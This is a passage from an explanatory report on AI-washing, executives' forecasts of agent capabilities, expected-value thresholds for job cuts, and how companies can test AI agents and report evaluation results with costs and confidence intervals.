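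Later cases involved start-ups. Global Relay's *SEC and SDNY signal eyes on AI-washing fraud* reports that the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Joonko, a bankrupt AI recruitment company, with fraud. In August 2026 the SEC filed settled charges against GenesisAI and its founder. The allegations in the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026) concern projected revenue, valuation and customer demand, so even this case wasn't mainly about what the technology could do.

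None of these cases concerned a large company's reasons for cutting jobs. Such a case would be much harder to prosecute, because layoffs usually have several causes and a forecast that AI will do the work isn't a lie if the executive believes it. But the SEC's interest may be widening. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* reports that the agency's head of enforcement has said staff are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

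Investors have trouble checking such claims. In Michael Spence's classic economic model, a signal is credible only if it is harder to send for someone who is bluffing. A job applicant's degree, for example, can be a credible signal of ability if less able people find it harder to earn. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that companies can now produce sophisticated AI claims for almost nothing, whatever their real abilities, so investors can't tell which claims are true.

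Although a job cut is a bigger commitment than a press release, it helps investors identify companies with working AI only if it hurts companies without it more, and investors can see the difference in time. A struggling company that cuts jobs saves wages immediately and may not suffer from the missing staff for a year or more. This could explain why investors no longer welcome such cuts.

Some of the clearest evidence that incentives matter comes from China. *Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) identified companies that had talked about AI a great deal before 2022 but invested little in it. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these companies talked about AI even more, but their real investment fell relative to others in their industry. Executives who had sincerely overestimated AI should have increased both. The selection of extreme cases is unlikely to explain the result, because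 extreme companies tend to drift back towards the average, and these moved further away. The study covers general claims about AI, not job cuts.

Chinese lenders seem to have rewarded this kind of talk. *Dissipation of Debt Financing Privilege on Corporate AI Washing* (2026) cites Liu and Li, who found that symbolic statements about AI made it substantially easier for companies to get bank loans. Such statements can therefore benefit a company even if its share price doesn't move.

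### What reaches the top

Even an executive who doesn't want to impress anyone can get a false picture from inside the company. An AI project usually has a senior sponsor who argued for it and wants it to succeed. Staff who depend on the sponsor have a reason to report good news promptly and delay bad news. A supplier hoping to renew its contract has a similar reason to choose flattering measures, such as the number of customer questions its agent closed, which can include questions from customers who gave up.

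Selective reporting can have a large effect even if nobody lies. Suppose a company runs ten pilots and three succeed. The results go up through three levels of management, and each level passes on every success but only half of the failures it hears about. On average, the chief executive hears about three successes and 0.9 failures, which makes the success rate look like about 77% instead of 30%.

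If this is common, executives would probably be more optimistic than their staff, especially at companies whose leaders have publicly committed to AI. A public benchmark would help only a little, because the executive would have seemingly better evidence from the company's own pilots. Information that reached the executive without going through the sponsor would help a lot more.

There is little direct evidence. Axios' *When AI messaging outruns the implementation* (2026) describes an analysis of employees' comments about AI in reviews of their companies. Where leaders' talk about AI had gone further than what the company had done, 27.5% of these reviews were negative, compared with 12.6% where both talk and execution were strong and 7.2% where execution came first. Employees at the first group of companies evidently knew something was wrong, but the reviews don't show what they told their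 managers, who may have heard the same complaints and ignored them.

Ma and colleagues also analysed how managers discussed AI in about 10,000 transcripts of calls with investors. Managers were consistently optimistic, but their optimism had no significant relationship with productivity, whereas employees' attitudes to AI did. This would fit bad news failing to reach senior managers, but managers may also know the bad news and keep it from investors. Employees' attitudes may be related to productivity because employees like AI better at companies where it works.

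Some companies have made their data on AI use misleading by setting targets for it. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (2026) describes "tokenmaxxing", in which companies track how much their employees use AI and penalise those who don't use up their quota. An employee can meet such a target by asking an agent to write reports that nobody needs. Executives then see rising use, which looks like evidence that staff find the tools valuable.

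Commonwealth Bank's reversed job cuts fit the same pattern, since team leaders were answering calls while the bank cited a fall in call volumes. The bank may have miscounted, and nobody has published the internal reports that would show whether it did. A company could check its own reporting by having someone outside the sponsor's department pick completed pilots at random and compare the original results with what the board was told.

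## When acting before the evidence is a sound bet

Even an executive with accurate reports and no career reason to please investors might act on capabilities that agents don't have yet. Reorganising a department around agents means rewriting procedures, connecting software and retraining staff. This can easily take a year or more, so the decision depends on what agents will be able to do when the company finishes.

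At the end of October 2025, the best agent matched a paid professional on 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A company that started a one-year reorganisation then would have finished less than two weeks before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scores 41.3%. If the company had designed the new department around the 2.5% figure, the design would have been out of date from the first day. A company that waited for the 41.3% result before starting won't finish until late 2027, when agents will probably be better again. They may also be cheaper, since Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 costs considerably less to use than Fable 5.1.

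This is a good argument, and low current benchmark scores don't refute it. Its strength depends on how well anyone can predict capability a year ahead and on what the company loses if the prediction is wrong.

### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

If a score rises from *s*₀ to *s*₁ in *t* months, its average doubling time is

*t* / log₂(*s*₁/*s*₀)

The score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in a little over 12 months. That is a 16.5-fold increase, or about four doublings, so the score doubled about every three months.

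Progress was much less even than the average suggests. In mid-June 2026 the best published score was still 4.17%, which implied a doubling time of about ten months. Extrapolating from that would have given roughly 6% in November, a seventh of the actual result. Part of the later rise came from better scaffolds and larger budgets. Companies can pay for those too, but the gain from adding a critic comes only once.

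A score capped at 100% can't keep doubling, so a common alternative to exponential growth is an S-shaped logistic curve, in which the odds of success (successes divided by failures) grow at a constant percentage rate. The curve is close to exponential while scores are low, then flattens as they approach the cap. The odds on the index rose from about 0.026 to about 0.7, doubling every 2.6 months.

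The cap may also be below 100%, because a second human freelancer would sometimes fail to match the first. The table shows what different assumptions imply if the average pace since October 2025 continues.

| Assumption | May 2027 | November 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| The score keeps doubling | About 160% | Over 600% |
| Logistic curve, cap of 100% | 78% | 95% |
| Logistic curve, cap of 80% | 68% | 78% |
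| The same number of points each month | 60% | 79% |

The executive's argument doesn't require exponential growth, since even linear growth would nearly double the score in a year. But all four rows depend on the remaining projects being as easy as the earlier ones. They may be harder, because the projects that Fable 5.2 failed are presumably not a random selection. If many of them need abilities that are improving slowly, the curve will flatten early.

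The Center for AI Safety counts operating professional software among the agents' weakest skills, and projects from architecture to video editing require it. If agents fail many of the remaining projects because of this weakness, a single improvement could let them complete those projects at around the same time.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Progress may also be speeding up. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

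Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on the main measure, Anthropic's version of Epoch's capabilities index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with the research. The cause matters for a forecast because, if AI is responsible, better models could speed up work on their successors. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people.

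Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The measured acceleration also depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that from public models alone, one could still claim that capabilities jumped once and otherwise kept improving at their old pace. An executive can't buy an internal model, although a model with similar abilities may be on sale within months.

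METR's finding strengthens the case for planning around future models. It is much weaker support for predicting when a particular company can do without a particular team, because it concerns well-specified tasks and METR is uncertain how performance on them relates to broader capability in practice.

### Why a trend doesn't date a job

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, but a job may depend on the task AI takes longest to do reliably. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, and AI becomes reliable at each one independently, at a random time over the next 24 months. After 18 months, AI would score about 75% on a benchmark of such tasks, but the chance that it could do all ten would be 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. On average, it wouldn't be able to do the last task until month 22.

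This example is too pessimistic because AI performance on different real tasks tends to improve together. A company can also redesign the job so that one person does the last two tasks for several teams. The company would then need fewer people, but how many depends on details of the work that trend lines don't show.

Progress is also uneven across fields. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it led Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164 on Epoch's general index but trailed it by 164 to 167 on the software engineering benchmarks. Fable 5.2 nearly doubled Opus 5.5's score on the Remote Labor Index, yet Mowshowitz found minimal gains over Opus 5.5 on some other benchmarks. Even an accurate forecast of the general index could therefore be wrong about how well a model will do an accounts department's work.

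AI is also likely to take over work one task at a time. At Epoch, for example, Hong and colleagues found that AI was ready to take over part of the basic chart-making but none of the remaining tasks in their test. A trend in the average score doesn't show which task will be next.

An executive therefore needs to estimate both the chance that scores will rise as expected and the chance that, if they do, the company can hand the job to AI. If these are 90% and 60%, the chance of both is 54%. Adding the small chance that AI can do the job even if scores disappoint, an executive who is nearly certain about the trend may still have only slightly better than even odds of being able to hand over the job.

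### How sure is sure enough

Whether 54% is enough depends mostly on how hard the decision is to undo. Suppose, using invented figures, that cutting staff now gains a company $10 million if the capability arrives in time and loses it $15 million if it doesn't. If the company waits, it gains $6 million if the capability arrives, because the company starts late, and nothing if it doesn't.

Let *p* be the chance that the capability arrives, *G* the gain from acting now, *L* the loss if the capability doesn't arrive, and *W* the gain from waiting if it does. Acting now is better if

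*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > *pW*

which rearranges to

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *G* − *W*)

With the figures above, the threshold is 15/19, or about 79%. Cutting has a positive expected value at any chance above 60%, but between 60% and 79% the company does better by waiting, because it can act after learning the answer. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open option value, and an executive who asks only whether a cut will probably pay off ignores that benefit.

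A pilot with the same gain but a loss of only 2 has a threshold of 2/6, or 33%. The table shows how the costs change the threshold for acting now.

| Situation | *G* | *L* | *W* | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job cut, original figures | 10 | 15 | 6 | 79% |
| The lost knowledge is very hard to replace | 10 | 30 | 6 | 88% |
| Former staff are easy to rehire | 10 | 5 | 6 | 56% |
| Competitors take customers while the company waits | 10 | 15 | 2 | 65% |
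| Waiting costs almost nothing | 10 | 15 | 9 | 94% |
| Reversible pilot | 10 | 2 | 6 | 33% |

At 54%, the company should run the pilot but not make the cut. Two executives with the same forecast can also reasonably choose differently if one runs a call centre with a ready supply of trained applicants and the other employs engineers who took ten years to learn the product.

A pilot that gains as much as a full job cut is better than the cut whenever there is any chance of failure, but real pilots usually cover less work and so gain less. If the pilot gains 8 instead of 10, waiting is best when the chance of success is below 50%, the pilot is best from 50% to about 87%, and the irreversible cut is best only above that. Without the option of a pilot, the threshold for the cut would be 79%.

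The example can overstate the cost of acting early, because it treats a capability that arrives six months late like one that never arrives. A company whose agents are late may need overtime and temporary staff for half a year, which could cost it 5 instead of 15. Faster progress shortens such delays, so METR's finding is relevant to both the chance and the cost of being wrong. But the delay will be short only if the agents' lack of ability is causing it. A better model won't recover knowledge that left with the staff, as Ford found with its quality inspectors.

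Much of a reorganisation is also reversible. A company can write down its procedures, collect past jobs to test agents on, clean up its databases and train reviewers without dismissing anyone. Most of this work is useful even if agents disappoint, and the company often needs the people it would have cut to do it. By starting now and leaving the job cuts until last, the company can gain most of the year at stake in the argument from timing.

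These are the company's gains and losses. *L* doesn't include the harm to employees who lose their jobs because of a bad forecast, so a bet can be sound for the company and still do more harm than good.

### Forecasts that were too bold and too cautious

Some famous forecasts about AI were badly wrong. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Five years later hospitals still needed radiologists, and a country that had followed his advice would have faced a shortage that took years to repair. In April 2019 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year, but Tesla had none in service at the end of 2020.

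Companies' forecasts about their own staffing have been wrong in the same direction. In McKinsey's surveys, more than twice as many respondents expected AI to reduce headcount within a year as later reported that it had.

Forecasts of benchmark scores have recently been too cautious. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the best model's time horizon at the end of the year, meaning the length of software task it would complete half the time. The best model then, Claude Opus 4.5, had a time horizon of about five hours. Her median forecast was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 and a 20% chance of more than about 40. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Ajeya Cotra, 2026), published on 5 March, she called this forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and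 she now expected more than 100 hours by December.

Much of the error came from the choice of trend. Cotra started from a rule of thumb of two doublings a year, based on data going back to 2019, and then raised her forecast a little. Her later calculations show how much the starting year matters.

| Period used for the trend | Doubling time | Forecast for the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | About 7 months | 16 hours |
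| 2024–2025 | About 4 months | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | About 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra thinks the previous year would have been a better guide than the previous seven. That is true in this case, but a short window also makes a forecast more sensitive to a single model, as the June scores on the Remote Labor Index show. *METR Time Horizons* used the faster trend and also drew a path that returned to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026. It warned that the measure covers only coding, on which AI companies focus disproportionately.

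Nobody can properly check Cotra's revised forecast of 100 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

Other specialists also underestimated the pace. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. That looks too low beside METR's estimate, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3. Anthropic may have been slow to recognise the change in its own models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

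It is too early to judge other forecasts. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this warning with a statement by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics, that he saw no significant impact of AI on the US labour market. McCrory's statement is evidence against the early end of Amodei's range, but the range runs until 2030.

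These prominent examples are not a fair sample. Still, people have tended to predict scores that were too low on well-specified tasks and to expect AI to replace people in messy work too soon. An executive can easily make both mistakes, first dismissing agents because of an old score and then, after a surprisingly high new one, assuming that AI will replace workers just as quickly.

### What turns a forecast into a bet

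A bad outcome doesn't prove that a decision was a mistake. A company that cuts jobs after correctly estimating an 85% chance of success will still fail about one time in seven. Another company may cut jobs with a 30% chance of success and get lucky. Nobody can tell these cases apart afterwards unless someone wrote down the probability beforehand.

The forecast also needs a date and a definition that can still be applied on that date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction about powerful AI by early 2027, but puts the chance of it coming true at around 6%. It criticises the prediction for being imprecise and for having no intermediate steps that could show whether it was on course. Cotra was more precise. She gave a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026, defining full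 automation to mean that firing all human technical staff would slow progress by only 25%.

A company can be just as exact about its own work. It might tell its board that there is a 70% chance agents will handle nine in ten routine insurance claims without correction by December 2027, with at least six in ten by June. If the June figure is four in ten, the company resumes hiring. Agents' results on the company's own insurance claims are a better measure than a public benchmark, which may be saturated by then or may never have included insurance.

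Resuming hiring works only if the company has kept the means to do it, such as the old process running in one office, a few people who can train others, and money set aside for recruitment. These precautions limit the damage from a failed cut, and they can also change whether the cut is worth making. In the earlier example, suppose they cost 1 whatever happens and reduce the loss from a failed cut from 15 to 5, or 6 including their cost. The gain from a successful cut falls from 10 to 9, and the chance of success needed to justify the cut falls from 79% to 67%. An executive who is 70% sure the cut will succeed should therefore wait if the precautions are not in place. If they are, cutting is better than waiting, though a good pilot might be better than either.

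## What an evaluation report must say to inform a deployment decision

An executive can realistically estimate whether deploying an agent will succeed only if someone has tested it on work like the company's own. Most published scores omit the figures that the decision depends on. One way to identify those figures is to ask what result would reverse the decision.

| Decision | Results that could reverse it |
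|---|---|
| Run a pilot | The agent produces nothing usable on a handful of the company's own cases |
| Deploy with human review | Few whole jobs are acceptable, checking takes too long, or reviewers miss too many faults, so that an accepted job costs more than it did before |
| Deploy without review | Uncaught errors are too frequent or too expensive, or the agent succeeds on one run and fails the same job on the next |
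| Cut jobs | Checking and redoing the work uses up the hours saved, or the test left out a large part of what the staff do |

Testing an agent on ten past cases is usually enough to decide whether to run a pilot. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time has only about a 6% chance of failing all ten, so ten failures are a good reason not to run one. If the agent succeeds at least once, a pilot will produce more useful numbers.

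For deployment with review, the most useful single figure is the total cost per accepted job, which is everything the company spends on a batch, including failed runs and checking, divided by the number of acceptable results. Including the cost of checking can change which agent is cheaper. If one agent costs $2 per run and succeeds 40% of the time, and another costs $10 and succeeds 80% of the time, the first costs $5 per accepted job before checking and the second $12.50. If checking each result takes $8 of staff time, the first costs $25 and the second $22.50.

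If no one reviews an agent's work, the kind of error matters as much as the number of errors. An agent that makes a $10 mistake on 5% of jobs costs the company an average of 50 cents per job. One that makes a $5,000 mistake on 1% of jobs costs an average of $50 per job, although its success rate is higher.

### One agent, two reports

Suppose an importer wants an agent to draft its customs declarations. The figures in this example are invented. The short version of the evaluation report is one line: "The agent scores 94% on customs declarations." The long version describes the same agent and the same test.

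| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Date and model | 2–6 November 2026, one fixed model version |
| Scaffold | The vendor's standard product, with the tariff database but without staff email |
| Evaluator | The importer's compliance team, which didn't know who had drafted what |
| Cases | 200 past declarations drawn at random |
| Fields filled in correctly | 94% |
| Whole declarations acceptable | 144 of 200, or 72% (95% interval 65–78%) |
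| Single-product shipments | 110 of 120, or 92% (85–95%) |
| Mixed shipments | 34 of 80, or 43% (32–53%) |
| Acceptable on all five runs | 104 single-product, 15 mixed |
| Clerks' own declarations acceptable | 195 of 200 |
| Clerk's time | 40 minutes to draft, 10 to check a draft |
| Faulty drafts that clerks missed when checking | 10% |
| Cost of a faulty declaration that goes out | $120 on average |
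| Agent's cost per draft | $2 |
| Not tested | Answering customs officers' questions, a fifth of the clerks' time |

The 94% is a rubric score, but a manager who sees only the short version will probably take it as the share of declarations the agent gets right. With clerks paid $48 an hour, the cost model from the earlier discussion of unreliable agents gives these costs per declaration:

| | If 94% were acceptable | All shipments, as measured | Single-product | Mixed |
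|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent without review | $9 | $36 | $12 | $71 |
| Agent with review | $13 | $22 | $14 | $35 |
| Clerk | $35 | $35 | $35 | $35 |

The short version therefore makes dropping review look like the best choice, even though an unreviewed agent would cost slightly more than the clerks. The importer should use the agent with review on single-product shipments and leave mixed shipments to the clerks, since the agent saves nothing on those.

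The importer can't tell from this test whether to drop review for single-product shipments. Dropping it would save money if the agent's true success rate were above about 90%, but the interval for that rate runs from 85% to 95%. The agent succeeded in all five runs on 87% of these shipments, compared with only about 65% expected if failures were independent. Its failures are concentrated in the same few declarations, so the importer can look for what those have in common and send that kind to a clerk.

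The long version also changes the estimate of how many jobs are at stake. If the importer files 1,000 declarations a month with the same mix of shipments, drafting them takes 667 hours. If the agent drafts the single-product declarations, the clerks would still spend about 397 hours checking its drafts, redoing some of them, and drafting the declarations for mixed shipments. They also spend about 167 hours a month answering questions from customs officers, a task nobody tested the agent on. The agent therefore saves about a third of the team's hours, while a manager who read the short version might have expected it to replace nearly all of the drafting.

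Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a similar invented case, in which a company is deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of benchmark problems and that engineers close tickets 32% faster, which is enough to justify deployment under the usual evaluation. They would instead measure the effects on five groups separately, including junior engineers, security engineers and the software's users, and follow them over time. They define the assistant's usefulness as the change in what people can do, which may include how well they work without it afterwards. Measuring this would reveal a loss of skill that the importer's report misses. But it takes months, and by then the vendor will have replaced the model.

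### What current standards cover

Much of the work on reporting standards aims to let readers work out how a score was produced. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, started from two reports whose scores for the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points. After an afternoon of reading, they still couldn't tell which to cite, because the reports used different scaffolds and the official scaffold had changed in the meantime.

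One proposal lists five things to disclose about an agent's run: the exact version of the benchmark, the scaffold, the model's settings, the cost, and a count of failures by type. A single person scored papers 0, 0.5 or 1 on each item. Eight papers that introduced well-known agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, and none disclosed the cost of running the models. Some of the marks are harsh. For example, the original SWE-bench paper got zero for its scaffold although it tested models without one. The missing costs are harder to excuse, because without them a reader can't tell whether a score took one attempt or a thousand.

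An evaluation report should identify the scaffold used. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports an Epoch AI finding that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points.

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, automatically checked about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score, so a buyer usually has nothing to compare a vendor's figure with. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes that independent non-profit auditors check every score in a model's launch announcement, which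 would give buyers the outside check they usually lack.

Full disclosure of this kind would have given the importer the top few rows of the long report. It wouldn't have included how long clerks need to check a draft or how much a mistake costs, because a benchmark's makers can't know either.

Salman and colleagues fit the two kinds of information together in a scheme with three levels:

- technical capability: whether the agent reaches a result that someone can check
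- system efficiency: the time, computing resources and money it uses
- organisational value: whether the work improves after counting supervision, correction, maintenance and the harm from errors

A vendor or a testing firm can measure technical capability and efficiency, but only the buyer can measure organisational value. Separating the three is a good way to test whether a report supports the claim made for it, since a technical score is no evidence of savings on labour. Salman and colleagues measured only capability and efficiency themselves. They also ask for repeated runs, scorers who don't know which system they are marking, and a record linking every score to the run that produced it. These safeguards would have helped in their own study, where two sets of results for the same 23 tasks differed on 8 tasks for one agent and 10 for the other. They couldn't tell from their records whether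 the agents had behaved differently or someone had marked the work differently.

Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews, which Elliot Stewart announced in *The Epoch Brief* in early October 2026, grade the benchmarks themselves. In the round that Mantell and Stewart reported later that month, Epoch rated one benchmark "Verified" and three "Flawed", and lacked the information to judge four more. Plain verdicts like these are easier for a buyer to use than the scores in *BetterBench* (2024), which assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 criteria.

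Such checks can change how readers should interpret a score. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. If every broken task rejected correct solutions, an agent that scored 60% would have solved 86% of the sound ones. Some broken tasks may also accept wrong solutions, so nobody should apply that correction mechanically. A "Verified" grade means that a benchmark measures what it is supposed to, which may be unrelated to the work planned for the agent, such as processing customs declarations.

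### Recording the expected benefit

*The Agentic Automation Canvas* (Lobentanzer, 2026) offers a free web form that users and developers fill in together before they build an agent. For each task, they record the current value of a measure, such as minutes per document, the value they expect, and how confident each side is. The form subtracts the minutes of human oversight from the time saved. Later results go into the same record, so anyone can compare them with what the team expected.

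A hospital that had filled in the form before buying an AI scribe would have seen that the advertised time saving was about equal to the time the whole task took.

The form handles errors less well. It rates a risk's likelihood and impact from low to critical, and a team can't subtract those ratings from a saving. On the importer's mixed shipments, the agent saves about nine minutes of a clerk's time per declaration, even after counting the time spent checking and redoing work, so the time entry would look good. But the cost of undetected errors and of the agent itself cancels that saving, which a team would see only if it estimated the cost of errors in money.

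Lobentanzer intends the form to support decisions to continue or stop a project, but not to be enforced. A team can therefore lower its expectations as results come in, although the form keeps version numbers, so a board could insist on seeing the first version. Lobentanzer is trying the form on several research and clinical projects and has not yet reported results. A review of AI's disappointments recommends the same approach, but he wrote that too, so it isn't independent support.

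### Running a local test

A company can get most of the long report from a test on its own past cases. It should draw these at random from recent months, because staff asked to suggest cases will remember the interesting ones. It then has to give the agent only what the employee had at the start, leaving out anything that gives the answer away, such as the final letter to the customer.

The company should also know how each case turned out, because the employee's original answer may have been wrong. If a customer successfully appealed a claim, the original decision is a poor standard for grading the agent's answer.

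The people who judge the results shouldn't know who did the work. The simplest way is to put the agent's and the employees' output in the same format, mix them, and ask the judges whether each piece could be sent out unchanged. This also shows how often the employees' work would pass, which belongs in the report because their work is rarely perfect. At the importer, the clerks' errors add $3 to the cost of each declaration. Judges may still recognise an agent's style, and asking them at the end to guess who did each job can show whether they did. If they guess well, their marks may reflect their opinion of AI.

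To find out how many faults reviewers miss, the company separately has ordinary staff check the drafts at their normal pace, then compares their verdicts with the careful ones. Staff will probably be more attentive in a test than in routine work six months later, so the figure is likely to be too low.

The company should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. Otherwise, a sponsor who hoped for 45 successes out of 50 and got 43 will find reasons why 43 is enough. With a pass mark of 45, an agent whose true success rate is 80% has about a 5% chance of passing by luck, but an agent with a true rate of 90% would fail 38% of the time.

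Testing several agents weakens the protection. If a company tests five agents that all have a true rate of 80%, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The protection also weakens when a team keeps adjusting one agent's instructions and retesting it on the same cases. The remedy in both situations is to hold back some cases and use them once, on the version the company means to buy.

### What 50 cases can show

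Suppose the agent succeeds on 45 of 50 cases. The usual formula for a 95% interval is unreliable for small samples with rates near 0% or 100%, so statisticians often prefer Wilson's. With an observed rate *p*, *n* cases and *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If an agent completes 45 of 50 test tasks, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its success rate is 79% to 96%. The agent failed one task in ten in the test, but its true failure rate could plausibly be one in five.

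| Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% |
| 360 of 400 | 87–93% |

Whether 50 cases are enough depends on the decision. In the earlier cost example, an agent with a reviewer who caught 90% of failures broke even at a success rate of about 46%. Even the bottom of the interval is far above that, so 50 cases are enough to show that the agent with a reviewer would cost less than a person. Without review, the agent had to succeed 82% of the time to cost less than a person. That rate lies inside the interval, so the company would need more cases. Dropping review saved money only if the agent succeeded more than about 96% of the time, which is at the very top of the interval, so a company with 45 successes should keep its reviewers.

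Measuring the rate of rare, expensive errors requires much larger samples. If an agent makes a serious error with probability *e*, the chance of seeing none in *n* cases is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *e* of roughly 3/*n*. Fifty cases without a serious error are compatible with an error rate of 6%, and a company that wants to show the rate is below 1% needs about 300 cases without a serious error. Where one mistake could be very expensive, keeping a human check on that step is usually more practical than trying to prove the agent safe.

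Comparing two agents also takes more cases than people expect. The six-point gap between Salman and colleagues' two agents has a 95% interval from −3 to 15 points. Both agents attempted the same 100 tasks. One completed 14 that the other failed, and the other completed 8 that the first failed. On the remaining 78, both had the same result, so those tasks gave no information about which agent completes more. A buyer choosing between two similar products may find price or ease of checking a better reason to choose than success rate.

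### What testing costs

Human marking is the main expense of the test. For the importer, marking five agent drafts and one clerk's declaration for each of 200 cases, at ten minutes each, takes 200 hours and costs $9,600. The manager with the short report would have deployed the agent without review, which costs about $13 more per declaration than the best choice. At 1,000 declarations a month, the test pays for itself in the first month. A company that files 50 a month would need more than a year to recover the expense, and should run a smaller test.

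Longer tasks take longer to grade. GDPval's graders took 109 minutes per result, and at that rate 50 results need about 91 hours of an expert's time. Checking that the tasks are sound takes additional time. jonathanpgabor notes in *Every Benchmark is Broken* that each task in the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 2 received an average of three hours of human review.

AI judges would be cheaper, but on freelance projects one passed two or three times as much work as human evaluators did. AI does better on narrower checks. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested how well AI models find errors in research papers that evaluate public policies. Detection rose from around 30% with the first reasoning models to 99% with the best model in July 2026, and the price of catching half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year. However, finding a specific error is a better-defined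 task than judging whether a client would accept a piece of work, and a high detection rate can come with many false alarms. A company could reasonably use AI to look for known kinds of error and have people evaluate a random sample of the work, including work the AI passed.

Tests also become outdated, so a report should give each test's version next to the date. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Terminal-Bench 2.1 as "legacy", and the firm now uses Terminal-Bench 4.0. According to *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro entered the firm's general index in fourth place in October 2026 and lost that position within days, when the firm updated the index. A report that said only "ranked fourth" would have been obsolete before most buyers read it.

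A company can reuse a local test after its results are out of date. It chooses the cases, cleans the files and establishes the right answers once, and then only has to run and mark the test for each new model. Rerunning a random sample of all the cases is better than rerunning only those the old model failed, because a new model can also fail at things its predecessor did well.

Companies could save money by sharing test results, but a vendor's contract may forbid it. Some database companies have long barred customers from publishing benchmark results without permission. Such terms are called DeWitt clauses, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose tests in the 1980s displeased Oracle. A company buying an agent should look for a similar clause before it signs, and ask the vendor to remove it. Even a clause that allows internal testing would let the vendor advertise its own figures while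 customers had to keep theirs private.

If the contract allows publication, the importer could publish its 72% result, along with the scaffold, the date and the number of cases, while keeping customers' declarations confidential. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) provides a common format and a public database for evaluation results, and doesn't require the agent's output on individual cases.

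## Whether better evidence changes what decision-makers do

The importer's long report can lead to a better decision than the one-line score only if the manager acts on it. Economists have tested whether people in charge act on evidence, mostly with mayors, civil servants and managers of small firms. Telling people something they didn't know often changes what they do. They respond much less to how reliable the evidence is, and organisations often fail to use what their own tests have shown to work.

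### Mayors and nail salons

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,818 Brazilian mayors who attended a convention in late 2016, shortly before their terms began. The researchers invited 881 of them, chosen at random, to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes on time. When the researchers phoned the town halls 15 to 24 months later, about 32% of the municipalities in the control group were using reminders. Attending the session raised that share by about 10 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly zero to 21. Only 38% of the invited mayors attended, so being invited raised the share by about four points on average.

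The conditions favoured adoption, because reminder letters are cheap and uncontroversial and an organisation that the mayors trusted hosted the session. Hjort and colleagues also can't rule out that a simple recommendation would have worked as well as the evidence.

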